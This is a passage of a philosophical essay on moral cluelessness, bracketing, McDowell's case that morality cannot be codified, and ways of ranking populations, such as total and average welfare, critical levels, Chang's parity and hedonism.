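X is certainly better for Ann. For Ben, X is better if the year is wet and Y if it is dry, and for Carol it is the other way round. In the bottom-up version, we set Ben and Carol aside and choose X for Ann's sake, even though Y has a higher total in both kinds of year. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that we should choose an option whose total is higher whatever happens. Top-down bracketing avoids this because Y is determinately better for the three people taken together. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

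The pseudonymous essay *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends choosing X. Ann has a complaint if we choose Y. Given what we know, Ben and Carol have no complaint about either policy, because neither is determinately better for them. If our reasons to help come from individual people, it seems wrong to overrule the only person who has a definite interest in the choice.

Impartial Partially supports this with a case from Shelly Kagan, in which an endless line of people has exactly one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone becomes 100 units better off, there is still exactly one person at each level, so someone who looked only at the overall pattern would see no improvement. The case suggests that we should pay attention to individuals and not only to overall patterns. But everyone in the line definitely gains, whereas if we choose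 X, either Ben or Carol will lose 20 units, and we can know this without knowing which of them it will be.

Mogensen illustrated this loss in his comment as a judge. Let "Twiggy" name whoever would receive 20 under policy Y. Twiggy is Carol in a wet year and Ben in a dry one, and either way would receive nothing under policy X. If Twiggy counts as a person with a complaint, that complaint is much bigger than Ann's. Defenders of bottom-up bracketing must explain why we should identify people by their ordinary names and not by descriptions like this one. DiGiovanni was more sympathetic and said that the essay moved him towards the bottom-up version, though he thought that moments in people's lives might be a better unit than whole people.

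Brian Hedden raises a more general objection, which applies to the donor too. When we cannot say which option is better for someone, the reasons on each side do not exactly balance, so a small reason elsewhere need not decide the matter, as the example of adding one unit to A shows. Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden assumes a particular way of weighing reasons, and that indeterminate effects may provide no reason at all. Their position is consistent, but it is a substantial claim. An effect of up to 1,000 in either direction still matters even when we cannot say which direction is more likely.

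### Preferences that go in a circle

Both versions of bracketing can also produce circular rankings. Suppose again that the year may be wet or dry, that the probability of each could be anything from 0 to 1, and that we have three plans.

| | Ann, either year | Ben, wet year | Ben, dry year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Green | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Blue | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Red ranks above Green because the comparison is indeterminate for Ben, so only Ann's outcome counts, and Red is better for her. Green ranks above Blue for the same reason. But Blue is better than Red for Ben in both kinds of year, by 8 or 10, which outweighs Ann's loss of 2. Blue therefore ranks above Red, and the three rankings form a cycle.

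A person with circular preferences may give something up for nothing. Suppose she has Red and will receive up to three offers, the first for a slightly worse version of Red, the second for Green and the third for Blue. Accepting an offer ends the process. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would swap Red for Blue at the third offer. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to Blue, and she prefers Green, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first would therefore lead to Green, and she prefers the worse version of Red, so she accepts the first. Yet she could have kept Red by refusing every offer.

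Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first discarding plans that ordinary comparisons of expected total welfare rule out. Blue has higher total welfare than either version of Red in both kinds of year, so only Green and Blue remain, and bracketing then favours Green. The person no longer ends up with the worse version of Red, but she chooses Green over it, although she would choose it over Green if those were her only two options. Kollin and colleagues accept this result, and add that their method may go wrong when someone could gather more information before choosing. If all three plans are available at once, their preferred rule allows any of them, so bracketing gives no guidance in that case.

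### What the rules need

A computer could apply any of these rules to the donor's choice. For maximality, it would check whether the difference in expected value is positive across the whole range from 0.45 to 0.55, and for Vinding's formula, it would find a midpoint and divide. Bracketing would also require a list of beneficiaries and how much each stands to gain or lose, but the rest is addition and comparison. Once someone has supplied the set of probabilities and the values of the outcomes, each rule can be stated in full and applied without moral insight. But none of the rules determines whether the donor's range should start at 0.45 or 0.50, and under maximality, whether she must give depends on where it starts.

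## Moral knowledge that cannot be written down as rules

The donor can state her standard in a sentence, but she does not know enough to apply it. In "Virtue and Reason", McDowell described the opposite problem. He argued that even people with plenty of moral knowledge, who can tell what a situation requires, could not write down a rule that would settle such cases for everyone else.

### Moral reasoning as deduction

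McDowell was arguing against a common picture of how a good person decides what to do. In this picture, she knows a general principle, notices a fact about the case in front of her, and draws a conclusion from the two:

- People should return what they borrow when the owner asks for it.
- I borrowed this ladder, and the owner is asking for it.
- So I should return this ladder.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a practical syllogism. If all good decisions worked this way, we could explain a good person's conduct by listing her principles and the facts she knew. Someone with no moral sensitivity could then decide just as well by using the same list.

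McDowell thinks nobody could write all of morality down as rules, because the author of any code, however subtle, would eventually meet a case where applying it mechanically struck her as wrong. Suppose a woman has borrowed a ladder, and its owner is drunk and wants it back so that he can climb into his ex-wife's bedroom. She should keep it for now. She need not have changed her mind about property, because the principle that borrowed things should be returned never fully expressed what she thought.

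### When kindness gives way to a right

In McDowell's main example, mentioned earlier, gentleness has to give way to somebody's right. He describes it only in outline, so suppose a woman is the executor of her brother's will. The brother left his watch to his daughter Ruth, but his son Tom has worn it since the funeral and will be very upset to lose it.

An executor who was merely gentle would let Tom keep the watch. McDowell assumes that a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct, so if it is right to give the watch to Ruth, a kind executor will see that. Her kindness must therefore include an ability to notice people's rights and to tell when to act on them, which we would normally call fairness. Any two virtues can bear on the same situation, so McDowell concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all. "Kindness" and "fairness" name different ways of exercising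 a single capacity.

If he is right, we cannot codify morality by writing a separate rule for each virtue. Suppose the executor tries to write down a rule that covers both kindness and fairness:

- "Do not upset people." This gives the wrong answer about the watch.
- "Do not upset people unless somebody has a right that requires it." This gives the right answer. But now suppose Tom is in hospital and will die within the week. Ruth is entitled to the watch today, yet it would be cruel to take it off his wrist.
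- "Do not upset people unless somebody has a right that cannot wait." This covers the hospital, but the executor still has to decide which rights can wait. Ruth may want to wear her father's watch at her wedding on Saturday.

McDowell predicts in a footnote that any general formula we find attractive will contain terms that create hard cases. "Cannot wait" is such a term. Each of the executor's exceptions left her with something new to judge, though her failure does not prove that a cleverer author would fail too.

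### Going on in the same way

If the executor has no rule, we may wonder whether her decisions are consistent or just a series of preferences. McDowell thinks this worry rests on a mistake about what it is to follow a rule, and he explains the mistake with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein.

A teacher asks a pupil to start at 2 and keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004 and 1,008. When the teacher objects, he sincerely insists that he is continuing in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits "add 2 until 1,000, and then add 4" as well as it fits "add 2". Those answers therefore don't show that he has a mental mechanism that reliably produces the right numbers, which is how we tend to think of understanding "add 2". The teacher could give him another rule for interpreting the first one, but he might misunderstand that too.

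McDowell accepts our confidence that a pupil taught to add 2 will write 1,002 after 1,000, but he thinks we misunderstand the basis for it. People go on in the same way because they share interests, reactions and a sense of what is similar to what, which the philosopher Stanley Cavell called "the whirl of organism". An imagined mechanism in the mind adds nothing to our grounds for confidence.

If arithmetic is objective even though it depends on a shared sense of similarity, then moral judgment can be too. The executor may be acting consistently when she gives Ruth the watch in one case and leaves it on Tom's wrist in the other, even if no formula captures what the two decisions have in common.

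McDowell acknowledges that there are no hard cases in mathematics, whereas people who have learned the word "kind" sometimes disagree about how to apply it, and argument doesn't always settle the matter. He doesn't accept that this must be because there is a formula nobody has managed to state, or because there is no right answer and people simply have to decide what to say. He thinks both explanations assume that a judgment can be correct only if somebody could, in principle, deduce it from a formula.

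Despite this example, "add 2" is codifiable, because it settles the next number for anyone who has learned to count in the usual way. If relying on that training counted as using moral or mathematical judgment, no rule would be codifiable, and the term would be useless.

### Seeing which fact to act on

McDowell's alternative to deduction starts from a man who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend. We can explain what he did by citing his concern for his friends and his knowledge that this one was in trouble. But the same explanation would work if he had gone while believing that he ought to be somewhere else, so it does not show that he acted well.

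Wallace illustrates this with a driver who stops to push a stranger's car out of a snow bank. She acts virtuously if she is on her way home from work, but not if she is taking a badly injured friend to hospital, even though she stops out of the same wish to help in both cases.

To understand a virtuous act, we need to know why the person acted on one concern rather than another. McDowell thinks one fact about the situation was salient to her, meaning she saw it as the fact to act on. A virtuous driver with a friend bleeding in the back seat sees the stranger's trouble and keeps going. If we could rank concerns in advance, the ranking could replace this kind of perception, but McDowell thinks no ranking would suit every predicament people might face.

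McDowell adds that for a virtuous person, the salient fact silences the reasons on the other side rather than outweighing them. If courage requires someone to go back into a burning house for a child, a truly courageous person will not regard the danger as any reason to stay outside. The size of the danger still matters, because it affects whether courage requires going in. This is a demanding view of virtue, and McDowell's case against codes does not depend on it. Someone who thinks that good people weigh danger against duty can still doubt that anyone could write down the weights.

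### Knowledge without a rule

McDowell thinks a virtuous person knows what to do on each occasion because she sees situations in a distinctive way, so his argument is not a sceptical one. She has this knowledge without a rule, unlike the clueless consequentialist, who has a rule but doesn't know what to do.

The commuter and the executor would need different kinds of help. The commuter who stops for the old woman would benefit from a list of everyone who will exist because she stopped and everything they will feel. The executor already knows that Tom will cry and that Ruth will be pleased, and a longer description of their feelings might not tell her what to do. If she lacks judgment, she needs experience, or a friend who can get her to see the situation differently. The contrast is less clear under complex cluelessness, where a person lacks both facts about the consequences and an agreed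 way to weigh her reasons.

McDowell claims only that a virtuous person ought to recognise the right answer in any case that has one. He does not claim that every situation has a satisfactory solution or only one right answer. He also thinks few of us can be confident of recognising the right answer, because selfish fantasies distort our view, and he recommends humility. Seeing a case correctly may take effort, and arguments can help even when they fall short of proof.

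It may seem strange to call this knowledge if nobody can derive it from a principle. Wallace considers two ways to make sense of it. In the first, the virtuous person intuits the right answer and can say nothing to support it. Wallace finds this unconvincing, because we expect the driver to be able to explain why she should stop on the way home but not on the way to hospital. He prefers to compare her to a wine connoisseur, who can explain what makes a particular bottle good without having a formula for good wine in general.

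We trust connoisseurs partly because they largely agree, but Wallace thinks people today disagree too much about virtue for the comparison to work well. McDowell could reply that there are several communities, each with its own experts. But then it is hard to see why anyone outside a community should care what its experts think, just as people who dislike wine can ignore wine critics. If equally thoughtful executors disagreed about the watch, each might feel sure of her answer and have no independent way to check it. McDowell has explained how moral knowledge could exist without rules, but he has not shown how much of it people have.

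### Three claims about codes

Philosophers make several claims when they say that morality is uncodifiable, and some are much stronger than others:

1. **The application claim:** people need judgment to apply moral rules.
2. **The rulebook claim:** no finite set of rules in non-moral terms fits all the correct moral verdicts.
3. **The algorithm claim:** no algorithm of any length could reproduce those verdicts.

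An algorithm is a finite set of instructions, so the rulebook claim is weaker than the algorithm claim only if we limit it to rules that a person could state, learn and follow. Both claims are about people or machines that already have all the relevant facts, since otherwise ordinary ignorance would make them true.

McDowell's examples support the application claim well. A person who knows that she should be kind still has to work out what would be kind, and even "add 2" is useless to someone who does not share our sense of how to go on. But the claim is compatible with a complete moral code, since there might be a correct rule for every case even if people needed training to use it.

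McDowell claims that morality cannot be written down as a rulebook, and he supports this mainly by appealing to experience. He expects any code to run into exceptions, and finds it quite implausible that an adult moral outlook could avoid them. Wittgenstein's "add 2" example removes an objection, since it suggests that people can think rationally and consistently without deducing everything from a formula. It does not show that morality lacks a formula, because "add 2" has one. McDowell's claim is therefore a reasonable conclusion from many failed attempts to write such a rulebook, but he has not proved it.

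McDowell's argument does not support the algorithm claim. He allows that a physiological mechanism might give us scientific grounds for predicting how someone will continue a series, but such a mechanism would not show that she was consulting a principle. An algorithm could likewise reproduce her verdicts without containing a rule that anyone could learn, as a trained AI model might.

The algorithm claim is also open to a direct objection. Suppose everything relevant to a case fits into a description of 2,000 characters, chosen from 30 symbols. There are then 30²⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions, or about 10²⁹⁵⁴. Most are gibberish, but the number is finite, so a table could in principle give the correct verdict for each intelligible description, or record that there is no single right answer. Longer descriptions would require a larger table, but it would still be finite as long as their length was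 limited. An algorithm that looked up cases in this table would never make a mistake.

The argument assumes that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Philosophers on both sides usually accept this assumption, which they call supervenience. But writing the table would require already knowing the verdicts, and nobody could learn from it what acts of kindness have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that both sides generally refuse to count such enormous lists as moral principles, partly because they include irrelevant details and explain nothing. Given its assumptions, the argument therefore refutes the algorithm claim but not the rulebook claim.

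### Adding exceptions to principles

In *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, Furlan (2024) defends uncodifiability against a popular approach in medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress base their influential textbook on four principles: respect people's autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. These can conflict, for example when a patient refuses a treatment that would help her. One solution is to make the principles more specific. Respect for autonomy might become a rule that when patients are no longer competent, doctors should follow the wishes they wrote down while they were.

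Furlan thinks this approach leads to a dilemma, because principles short enough to learn are too vague to settle many cases, while detailed ones become too numerous and complicated to use. He compares the result to the United States tax code, which he says has 70,000 pages. More detailed rules can also conflict, which creates a need for still more rules. These problems are a good reason to teach doctors judgment as well as rules, but not to think a complete code is impossible, since accountants do manage to use the tax code.

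Furlan's more ambitious argument starts from holism about reasons, the view that a fact which counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it at a party but a reason not to at a funeral. Furlan argues that infinitely many combinations of non-moral facts could affect our reasons in this way, so no finite principle could take account of them all. He is replying to Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who thinks particularists have shown only that people are bad at formulating principles.

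A finite principle can cover infinitely many cases. "Add 2" applies to infinitely many numbers, and the rule that more goats in Texas are better than fewer applies to any number of goats. So Furlan would have to show that the exceptions to moral principles don't follow a finite rule. His more cautious remark, that we can't assume a suitable principle exists, is easier to defend, but it doesn't rule out Sinnott-Armstrong's explanation.

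### Must a concept we can learn follow a pattern?

Frank Jackson, who devised the case of Jill and the three drugs, developed an important objection to uncodifiability with Philip Pettit and Michael Smith. Their essay *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024, first published in 2000) begins with an example of how closely our moral judgments follow descriptive information. We hear that somebody broke a promise, and we think he acted wrongly. Then we learn that he had to break it to save a life, and we decide he was right. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we go back to our original judgment.

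In Furlan's presentation, their argument relies on our ability to apply moral words to new cases. A child who hears adults call various acts "wrong" will soon use the word for acts that nobody has discussed with her. She must have picked up on something the acts have in common, even if it is complicated and she cannot say what it is. If wrong acts followed no descriptive pattern, we would call acts wrong at random, and "right" and "wrong" would not differ in meaning.

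McDowell agrees that pupils learn a remarkable amount from a few examples, but he thinks it would be even more remarkable if they had to guess a formula that their teachers could not state. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that pupils need not guess any formula. They only have to become sensitive to the pattern, as they do in Jackson, Pettit and Smith's own example of learning what counts as a game. This reply is fair, but it weakens their objection to the rulebook claim, because if people can follow a pattern that they find hard to state, the existence of a pattern does not guarantee a rule that anyone could use.

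Furlan likewise accepts that there is a pattern but denies that it can be codified. He compares moral patterns to the pattern that nearly all crows are black, which holds even if some crow is white. This comparison does not explain enough, because a person with good judgment also recognises the exceptions. When she should leave the watch with Tom, this doesn't surprise her as a white crow would. Furlan's comparison with art is better, because critics can explain why a particular painting is good by pointing to its balance or harmony, although nobody has a procedure for producing good paintings.

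*Patterns, Particularism and Seeing the Similarity* (2002) draws on Wittgenstein to argue that patterns in our use of words emerge from our practice of seeing things as similar. Speakers help to determine the pattern by judging what is similar, so someone who explains the word "game" by giving examples and adding "and similar things" is not hiding ignorance of the real definition. This may explain how "kind" can have a stable meaning without a definition in non-moral terms. But we expect people to justify their judgments by pointing to differences between cases, so the similarities they see cannot be independent of the descriptive facts.

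Some particularists hold the shapelessness thesis, which says that the acts to which a moral word correctly applies have no natural feature in common. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), Tsu defends the thesis against the objection that words apply to things because of how those things are. Tsu concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have given no compelling reason to reject the thesis, and that it may still be true.

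Tsu holds that morality cannot, even in theory, be codified into necessarily true principles linking natural facts to moral ones. This covers both principles that settle whether an act is right and weaker ones stating what always counts for or against an act. However, in *Defending moral particularism*, Tsu calls the defence negative because it answers two prominent arguments for principles but provides no positive evidence against them. If the defence succeeds, it leaves open whether there is a moral code.

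### Principles that leave room for judgment

The application claim would be a serious problem for moral theories only if principles were incompatible with judgment. Furlan reports that Onora O'Neill and Roger Crisp argue they are compatible. All principles are somewhat indeterminate, so Kantians and utilitarians can accept that people need judgment to apply theirs. Wallace makes a similar point about Kant's categorical imperative, the demand that we act only on maxims we could will as universal law. It might require us to be helpful, but we would still need judgment and imagination to see what would help a particular person. McDowell's complaint about applying rules "mechanically" therefore doesn't apply to many philosophers who believe in moral principles.

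Furlan replies that theories based on a single principle leave too little for judgment to do, because if only one thing matters, we know what to look for before we examine the case. He also objects to theories that give different advice at different levels, such as Henry Sidgwick's view that utilitarians should sometimes encourage people not to think as utilitarians. Mathematicians also use informal proofs, but unlike ethicists, they could supply formal ones if asked.

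He is right that a utilitarian cannot prove that each of her decisions is correct. But like the investor with the index fund, she can choose by one method and believe that something else makes the choice good, without contradicting herself.

In another reply, Wallace agrees with McDowell that a general principle may be unable to capture a virtuous person's whole conception of how to live. But he argues that Kantian principles are meant to limit how people pursue their aims, not to describe a good life in full, and these limits might be codifiable even if the rest is not. For instance, a simple rule forbids the executor to sell the watch and keep the money, though no rule tells her how to break the news to Tom. McDowell could respond that Ruth's right is also such a limit, and that the executor needed judgment to see that it could wait while Tom was dying. Wallace's reply shows that parts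 of morality may be codifiable, but it doesn't establish which parts.

McDowell suspects that people think something like utilitarianism must be true partly because they assume there must be a decision procedure. Utilitarians who offer only a criterion of rightness do not make this assumption. They can readily accept the application claim but have more trouble with the rulebook claim. If the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, a single short rule fits every correct verdict about what to do, and the executor could apply it to the watch once she knew all the consequences. McDowell would have to say that this rule gives the wrong verdicts, or that nobody can tell which balance is greatest without the kind of judgment the rule was supposed to replace.

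## Whether ranking outcomes takes judgment

Utilitarians who want the greatest balance of pleasure over pain can rank outcomes by that balance. Many other consequentialists say only that the right act is the one with the best consequences. We can apply the full-information test to "best" by asking whether these consequentialists could rank outcomes if they knew all the facts.

Suppose a government must choose between two policies and knows exactly what each will lead to. One leads to a future with 10 billion people, each with a lifetime welfare of 8, and the other to a future with 12 billion people, each at 7. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. For now, suppose also that a stated rule determines a life's number from a complete description of that life.

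| | 10 billion people at level 8 | 12 billion people at level 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 80 billion | 84 billion |
| Average welfare | 8 | 7 |

The government should choose the larger population if the better future is the one with more total welfare, and the smaller population if it is the one with higher average welfare. Either rule is easy to apply. But two ministers who disagree about which rule to use may already agree on every fact about both futures, in which case more information would not resolve their disagreement.

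Their trouble has three possible explanations. Perhaps one way of ranking populations is correct, but nobody has identified it. Perhaps neither future is better, and they are not equally good either. Or perhaps one future is better, but only a person with good judgment can tell which.

### The same question inside the bednet case

The donor with $3,000 faces a small version of the ministers' disagreement. Greaves worries about population effects, and whether those effects are good or bad is partly a question of value. The donor would still face that question even if they knew everything that was going to happen.

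Suppose she learns that her gift will lead to 100 additional people over the coming centuries, each with a welfare of 7, in a world where the average is 8. She also learns that the crowding will reduce everyone else's welfare by a total of 500 units. If the new lives count as a benefit, they add 700 units, and the gift does 200 units of good overall. If adding a person is neutral in itself, only the crowding counts, and the gift does 500 units of harm. The gift also lowers average welfare, because the new people are below the average and everyone else loses a little.

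In the earlier calculation, the donor had a credence of 0.6 that a larger population would be better. That number reflected both ignorance of fact and uncertainty about value, which together make up her cluelessness. A complete description of the future would remove her doubts about crowding and growth, but she would still not know whether to value the 100 new lives at +700 or 0.

### A correct rule that nobody has identified

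The total and the average are not the only candidates. Another rule counts each life only by how far it rises above some critical level, *c*:

value = number of people × (welfare level − *c*)

If *c* is zero, this is the same as the total rule. In billions of units, the larger population beats the smaller one by:

12 × (7 − *c*) − 10 × (8 − *c*) = 4 − 2*c*

The larger population is better if *c* is below 2 and worse if *c* is above 2. No description of the two futures includes the value of *c*.

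Each rule has implications that are hard to accept. Under the total rule, a trillion people with lives at level 0.1, barely worth living, would be better than either of the government's options, because their total is 100 billion. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Under the average rule, if everybody were in agony at −10, creating more people at −5 would be an improvement. If *c* is 2, creating people at level 1 makes the world worse, although their lives are worth living.

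These problems may only mean that no one has found the right rule yet. If so, the ministers lack knowledge, but about value rather than the future. Finding the rule might take great insight, but that would not make the rule uncodifiable. Discovering how to solve quadratic equations took insight, and schoolchildren now solve them with a formula.

The ministers might give each rule a credence, as they do with other things they are unsure of. This works if they are unsure only about *c*. With a credence of 0.7 that *c* is 0 and 0.3 that it is 4, the expected advantage of the larger population is (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × −4) = 1.6 billion units. It works less easily if they are unsure whether to rank populations by total or average welfare. The total rule favours the larger population by 4 billion units of total welfare, and the average rule favours the smaller by one unit of average welfare. To compare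 these, the ministers would need an exchange rate between total and average welfare, and neither rule includes one.

### Outcomes that are neither better, worse nor equal

The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that two things need not be equally good just because neither is better than the other. One of her examples is the choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Each is better in some ways, and many people would say that neither is better overall.

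The small-improvement argument is meant to show that the two careers are not equal either. Suppose they were, and the accountant's salary then rose by $500 a year. The improved accounting job would be better than the original, which is as good as skydiving, so it would also have to be better than skydiving. But a person who was torn between the careers will probably still be torn. If the extra money does not make accounting the better career, the two were not equal.

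We can apply the same test to the government's choice. Suppose a minister thinks that neither future is better. Her officials then find a way to raise everyone in the smaller population from 8 to 8.01. This plainly improves that future, but it seems unlikely to convince her that it is now better than the other one.

A small improvement also failed to settle the donor's choice because the donor's credences were imprecise, but the ministers know exactly what will happen. So when a small improvement does not settle a choice, we cannot tell from that alone whether probabilities or values are responsible.

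The argument also depends on the claim that the improved option is not better, but being torn shows only that someone does not believe it is better. One future might be better by a margin she cannot detect, or the word "better" might be vague and these futures borderline cases. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone does not rule out vagueness. She also argues that we can settle a case of vagueness by stipulation, but not a hard choice. Deciding that a man with fewer than 10,000 hairs is bald leaves no further question about whether he is bald, but if the ministers decide to call the smaller population "better", they will still wonder which future to bring about.

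Some philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, argues that they can be compared but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". The distinction matters to her because she finds it plausible that nobody can justify a choice between incomparable things. If the options are on a par, reasons can still bear on the choice.

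Her argument that the options are comparable uses a chain of small changes. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, so we can compare the two. The chain continues with sculptors who are each slightly more creative than the last, ending with Michelangelo. It seems that such a small difference could never make the next sculptor incomparable with Mozart, so Michelangelo should be comparable with him too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument depends on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Similar reasoning would make a single grain of sand a heap, since removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. I think Elson's objection leaves the choice between parity and incomparability open, but it does not affect the argument against equality.

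Neither view implies that ranking outcomes takes judgment. A rule could leave some outcomes unranked, for example by counting one population as better than another only if it ranks higher for every value of *c* from 0 to 4. The larger population's advantage then runs from +4 billion to −4 billion, so neither future is better. If welfare in the smaller population rises to 8.01, the range becomes +3.9 billion to −4.1 billion, and still neither is better.

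Chang discusses Joshua Gert's proposal for a different kind of rule with gaps. Gert represents each item's value by an interval and counts one item as better than another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. This rule goes wrong when the smaller population is improved. As *c* goes from 0 to 4, the value of that population falls from 80 billion to 40 billion before the improvement, and from 80.1 billion to 40.1 billion after it. The intervals overlap, so Gert's rule doesn't count the improved future as better, even though everyone in it is better off. Comparing the futures at each value of *c* avoids this, because the improved one is always ahead by 0.1 billion.

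A rule with gaps may also help with the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit's argument moves through a series of populations, each larger and slightly worse off than the one before, yet apparently better. In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang uses parity to resist this argument while still accepting that a large gain in numbers can make up for a small loss in quality. If at least one step leads to a population that is merely on a par with the one before it, we can no longer infer that the last is better than the first. Similarly, our rule does not rank a trillion people at level 0.1 above 10 billion at level 8, because if *c* is 4, each of the trillion lives counts as −3.9. But it does not rank them below the 10 billion either, because they come out ahead if *c* is 0. Many people will want to say that the trillion barely tolerable lives are worse.

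### Acting on an incomplete ranking

Effective altruists may not need a complete ranking to act. Herlitz (2019), in *Cluelessness and rational choice*, argues that cluelessness leaves their view only partly able to determine what they ought to do, which he calls practical incompleteness. He thinks they should accept this rather than become sceptics, and combine their view with a method for choosing when it doesn't settle what to do.

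The government can still use an incomplete ranking to exclude some options. Suppose a third policy leads to 10 billion people at level 6. That outcome is worse than 10 billion at level 8 by every rule we have considered, so the ministers should reject the policy. They may then choose between the other two policies on other grounds, such as which one they promised at the last election.

Herlitz notes that some decision rules, combined with incomplete principles, permit a series of choices that leaves the agent worse off, as when the donor cancels an improved gift and then makes the original one. The ministers could likewise swap the improved smaller population for the larger one, and later swap the larger one for the original smaller population. Herlitz suggests that one plausible way to avoid such results is to allow agent-centred reasons, which depend on the agent's own position or commitments.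 The ministers' election promise could be such a reason, and keeping it would stop them from changing plans halfway.

This middle position is attractive because it requires neither a complete rule nor a perfect judge. But it is a concession for a consequentialist who thought that only the value of outcomes mattered, since something else now decides among the remaining options. The ministers also still have to know where their ranking has gaps. If *c* could be anything from 0 to 1.5, the larger population would be better for every value of *c*, and there would be no gap.

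### What happiness is

So far we have assumed that some rule assigns each life its number. Rosalind Hursthouse (1991), in *Virtue Theory and Abortion*, gives a reason to doubt that this is easy. She was defending virtue ethics, which holds that an act is right if it is what a virtuous person would do, and that a virtue is a trait people need to flourish. Critics complained that the idea of flourishing was hopelessly obscure.

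Hursthouse replied by setting out utilitarianism in the same form. Its first premise is that an act is right if it promotes the best consequences, and its second is that the best consequences are those that contain the most happiness. The first premise gives no guidance without the second, and the second gives none until we know what happiness is. She calls happiness a "rich and difficult" concept and points out that people have argued about it ever since Mill distinguished higher pleasures from lower ones. So utilitarians have the same kind of trouble applying their theory as virtue ethicists do.

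For example, suppose we have complete descriptions of two lives a woman might lead, including every feeling she would have in each. In one, she brings up a difficult child, writes two good novels and is anxious much of the time. In the other, she has no children, plays cards with people she likes and is nearly always cheerful. People will still disagree about which life is happier.

The answer could change the government's decision. If the 12 billion people live like the novelist, they might score 7 on one measure of happiness and 9 on another. At 9, the larger population has both the higher total, 108 billion against 80 billion, and the higher average. The ministers would then not need to choose between the two rules.

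Still, a dispute about happiness does not show that recognising it takes judgment. Each side may have a definition that anyone could apply, and one of those definitions may be right. Hursthouse's reply works as a defence of virtue ethics, since it shows that utilitarians have an obscure concept too. But the disagreement she describes could arise either because recognising happiness takes judgment or because the right rule for recognising it is unknown.

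Her remarks about experience support the judgment explanation more directly. She denies that an adequate moral theory must give guidance that any reasonably clever adolescent could follow. She says there are young mathematical geniuses but rarely, if ever, young moral geniuses, and she takes this to reveal something about moral knowledge. If all we lacked were a rule for ranking lives, a clever fifteen-year-old who was told the rule could rank them as well as anyone.

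According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adolescents give bad advice more because they are often mistaken about what is beneficial than because they can't predict what will happen. A utilitarian could answer that prediction is the problem. The full-information test separates the two explanations. If we gave the fifteen-year-old complete descriptions of both lives the woman could lead, he would have nothing left to predict. If he still could not see why anyone would choose to write the novels, his problem would be his understanding of what makes a life good.

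### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist can reply that happiness is a difficult concept only if we make it one. He holds that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil, and he tells us how to count them. Hooker points out in *The Collapse of Virtue Ethics* (2002) that "Choose the act with the best consequences" conveys little until we know what has value. The rule becomes informative if pleasure is what has value, because an act is then permissible only if no alternative would produce more of it. Hooker contrasts this with W. D. Ross's theory, which lists several basic duties. Even after explaining every duty on the list, Ross can tell us only to do whatever the most important duty in the situation requires.

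Hursthouse also argues that nobody would take serious advice from a person who had no views about what is worthwhile. If I were wondering whether to give up an academic career to become a doctor in a poor country, I would not ask someone who said she knew nothing about what matters in life. But the hedonist thinks that only pleasure is worthwhile, so he meets Hursthouse's requirement without accepting that applying his theory takes wisdom.

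Hooker observes that even a fairly crude act-utilitarianism leaves room for judgment, because people have to weigh very different pleasures and pains. If a man has toothache at a concert, we might compare the two feelings by asking how much toothache he would put up with to hear the music. If he would accept ten minutes of toothache for an hour of music, we could score a minute of pain at −6 and a minute of music at +1. But these scores may not measure pleasure. He might value the concert because his daughter is playing in it, and would have come even if he expected to enjoy it less.

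The hedonist could stipulate a measure, such as the reading on some future brain scanner. Anyone could then rank outcomes by adding up the readings, so there would be no conceptual obstacle under the full-information test. But we could no longer be sure that the top-ranked outcomes were good. Suppose 10 billion people could either live ordinary lives with a reading of 8 or spend their lives asleep on a drug that gives them pleasant dreams and a reading of 9. The sleepers have the higher total and the higher average, but most of us would not choose that future for our children. An arbitrary standard can be just as easy to apply, so ease of application is no reason to accept the hedonist's measure.

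If the hedonist adds friendship and knowledge to his list of goods, his theory becomes more plausible, but he has to say how much pleasure a friendship is worth. He can stipulate a number for that too, and again we can ask whether it is right. So stipulation can make his theory codifiable, but only by making it less plausible as an account of what is good.

This is a drawback only if hedonism is false. Bentham believed that pleasure is the only good and did not merely stipulate it for convenience. Someone who agrees with him can say that the sleepers do have the better future and that our reluctance to accept this is a prejudice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that virtue ethicists consider a life devoted to physical pleasure wasted, but accept that they have no conclusive argument from premises a happy hedonist would grant. For a convinced hedonist with a reliable way of measuring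 pleasure, the only obstacle to ranking outcomes is a lack of knowledge about them.

### Telling judgment from an unknown rule

The failure of every rule so far does not show that ranking outcomes takes judgment, because we would also expect this if the correct rule were hard to find. Nor is it shown by the fact that some people rank outcomes well without being able to say how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that a good person can respond to the right reasons even if she can't articulate her response. But there may be a rule even when people can't state it. Native speakers of English, for example, can tell that "a red big bus" sounds wrong long before anyone teaches them a rule about the order of adjectives.

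Better evidence would come from people who accept the same rule and the same facts but still reach opposite verdicts. According to the encyclopedia's entry on virtue ethics, as medical ethics grew in the 1960s and 1970s, more and more utilitarians and deontologists found that they agreed on general rules but took opposite sides on controversial issues. However, they had no complete descriptions of the consequences, so some of them may have disagreed about the facts.

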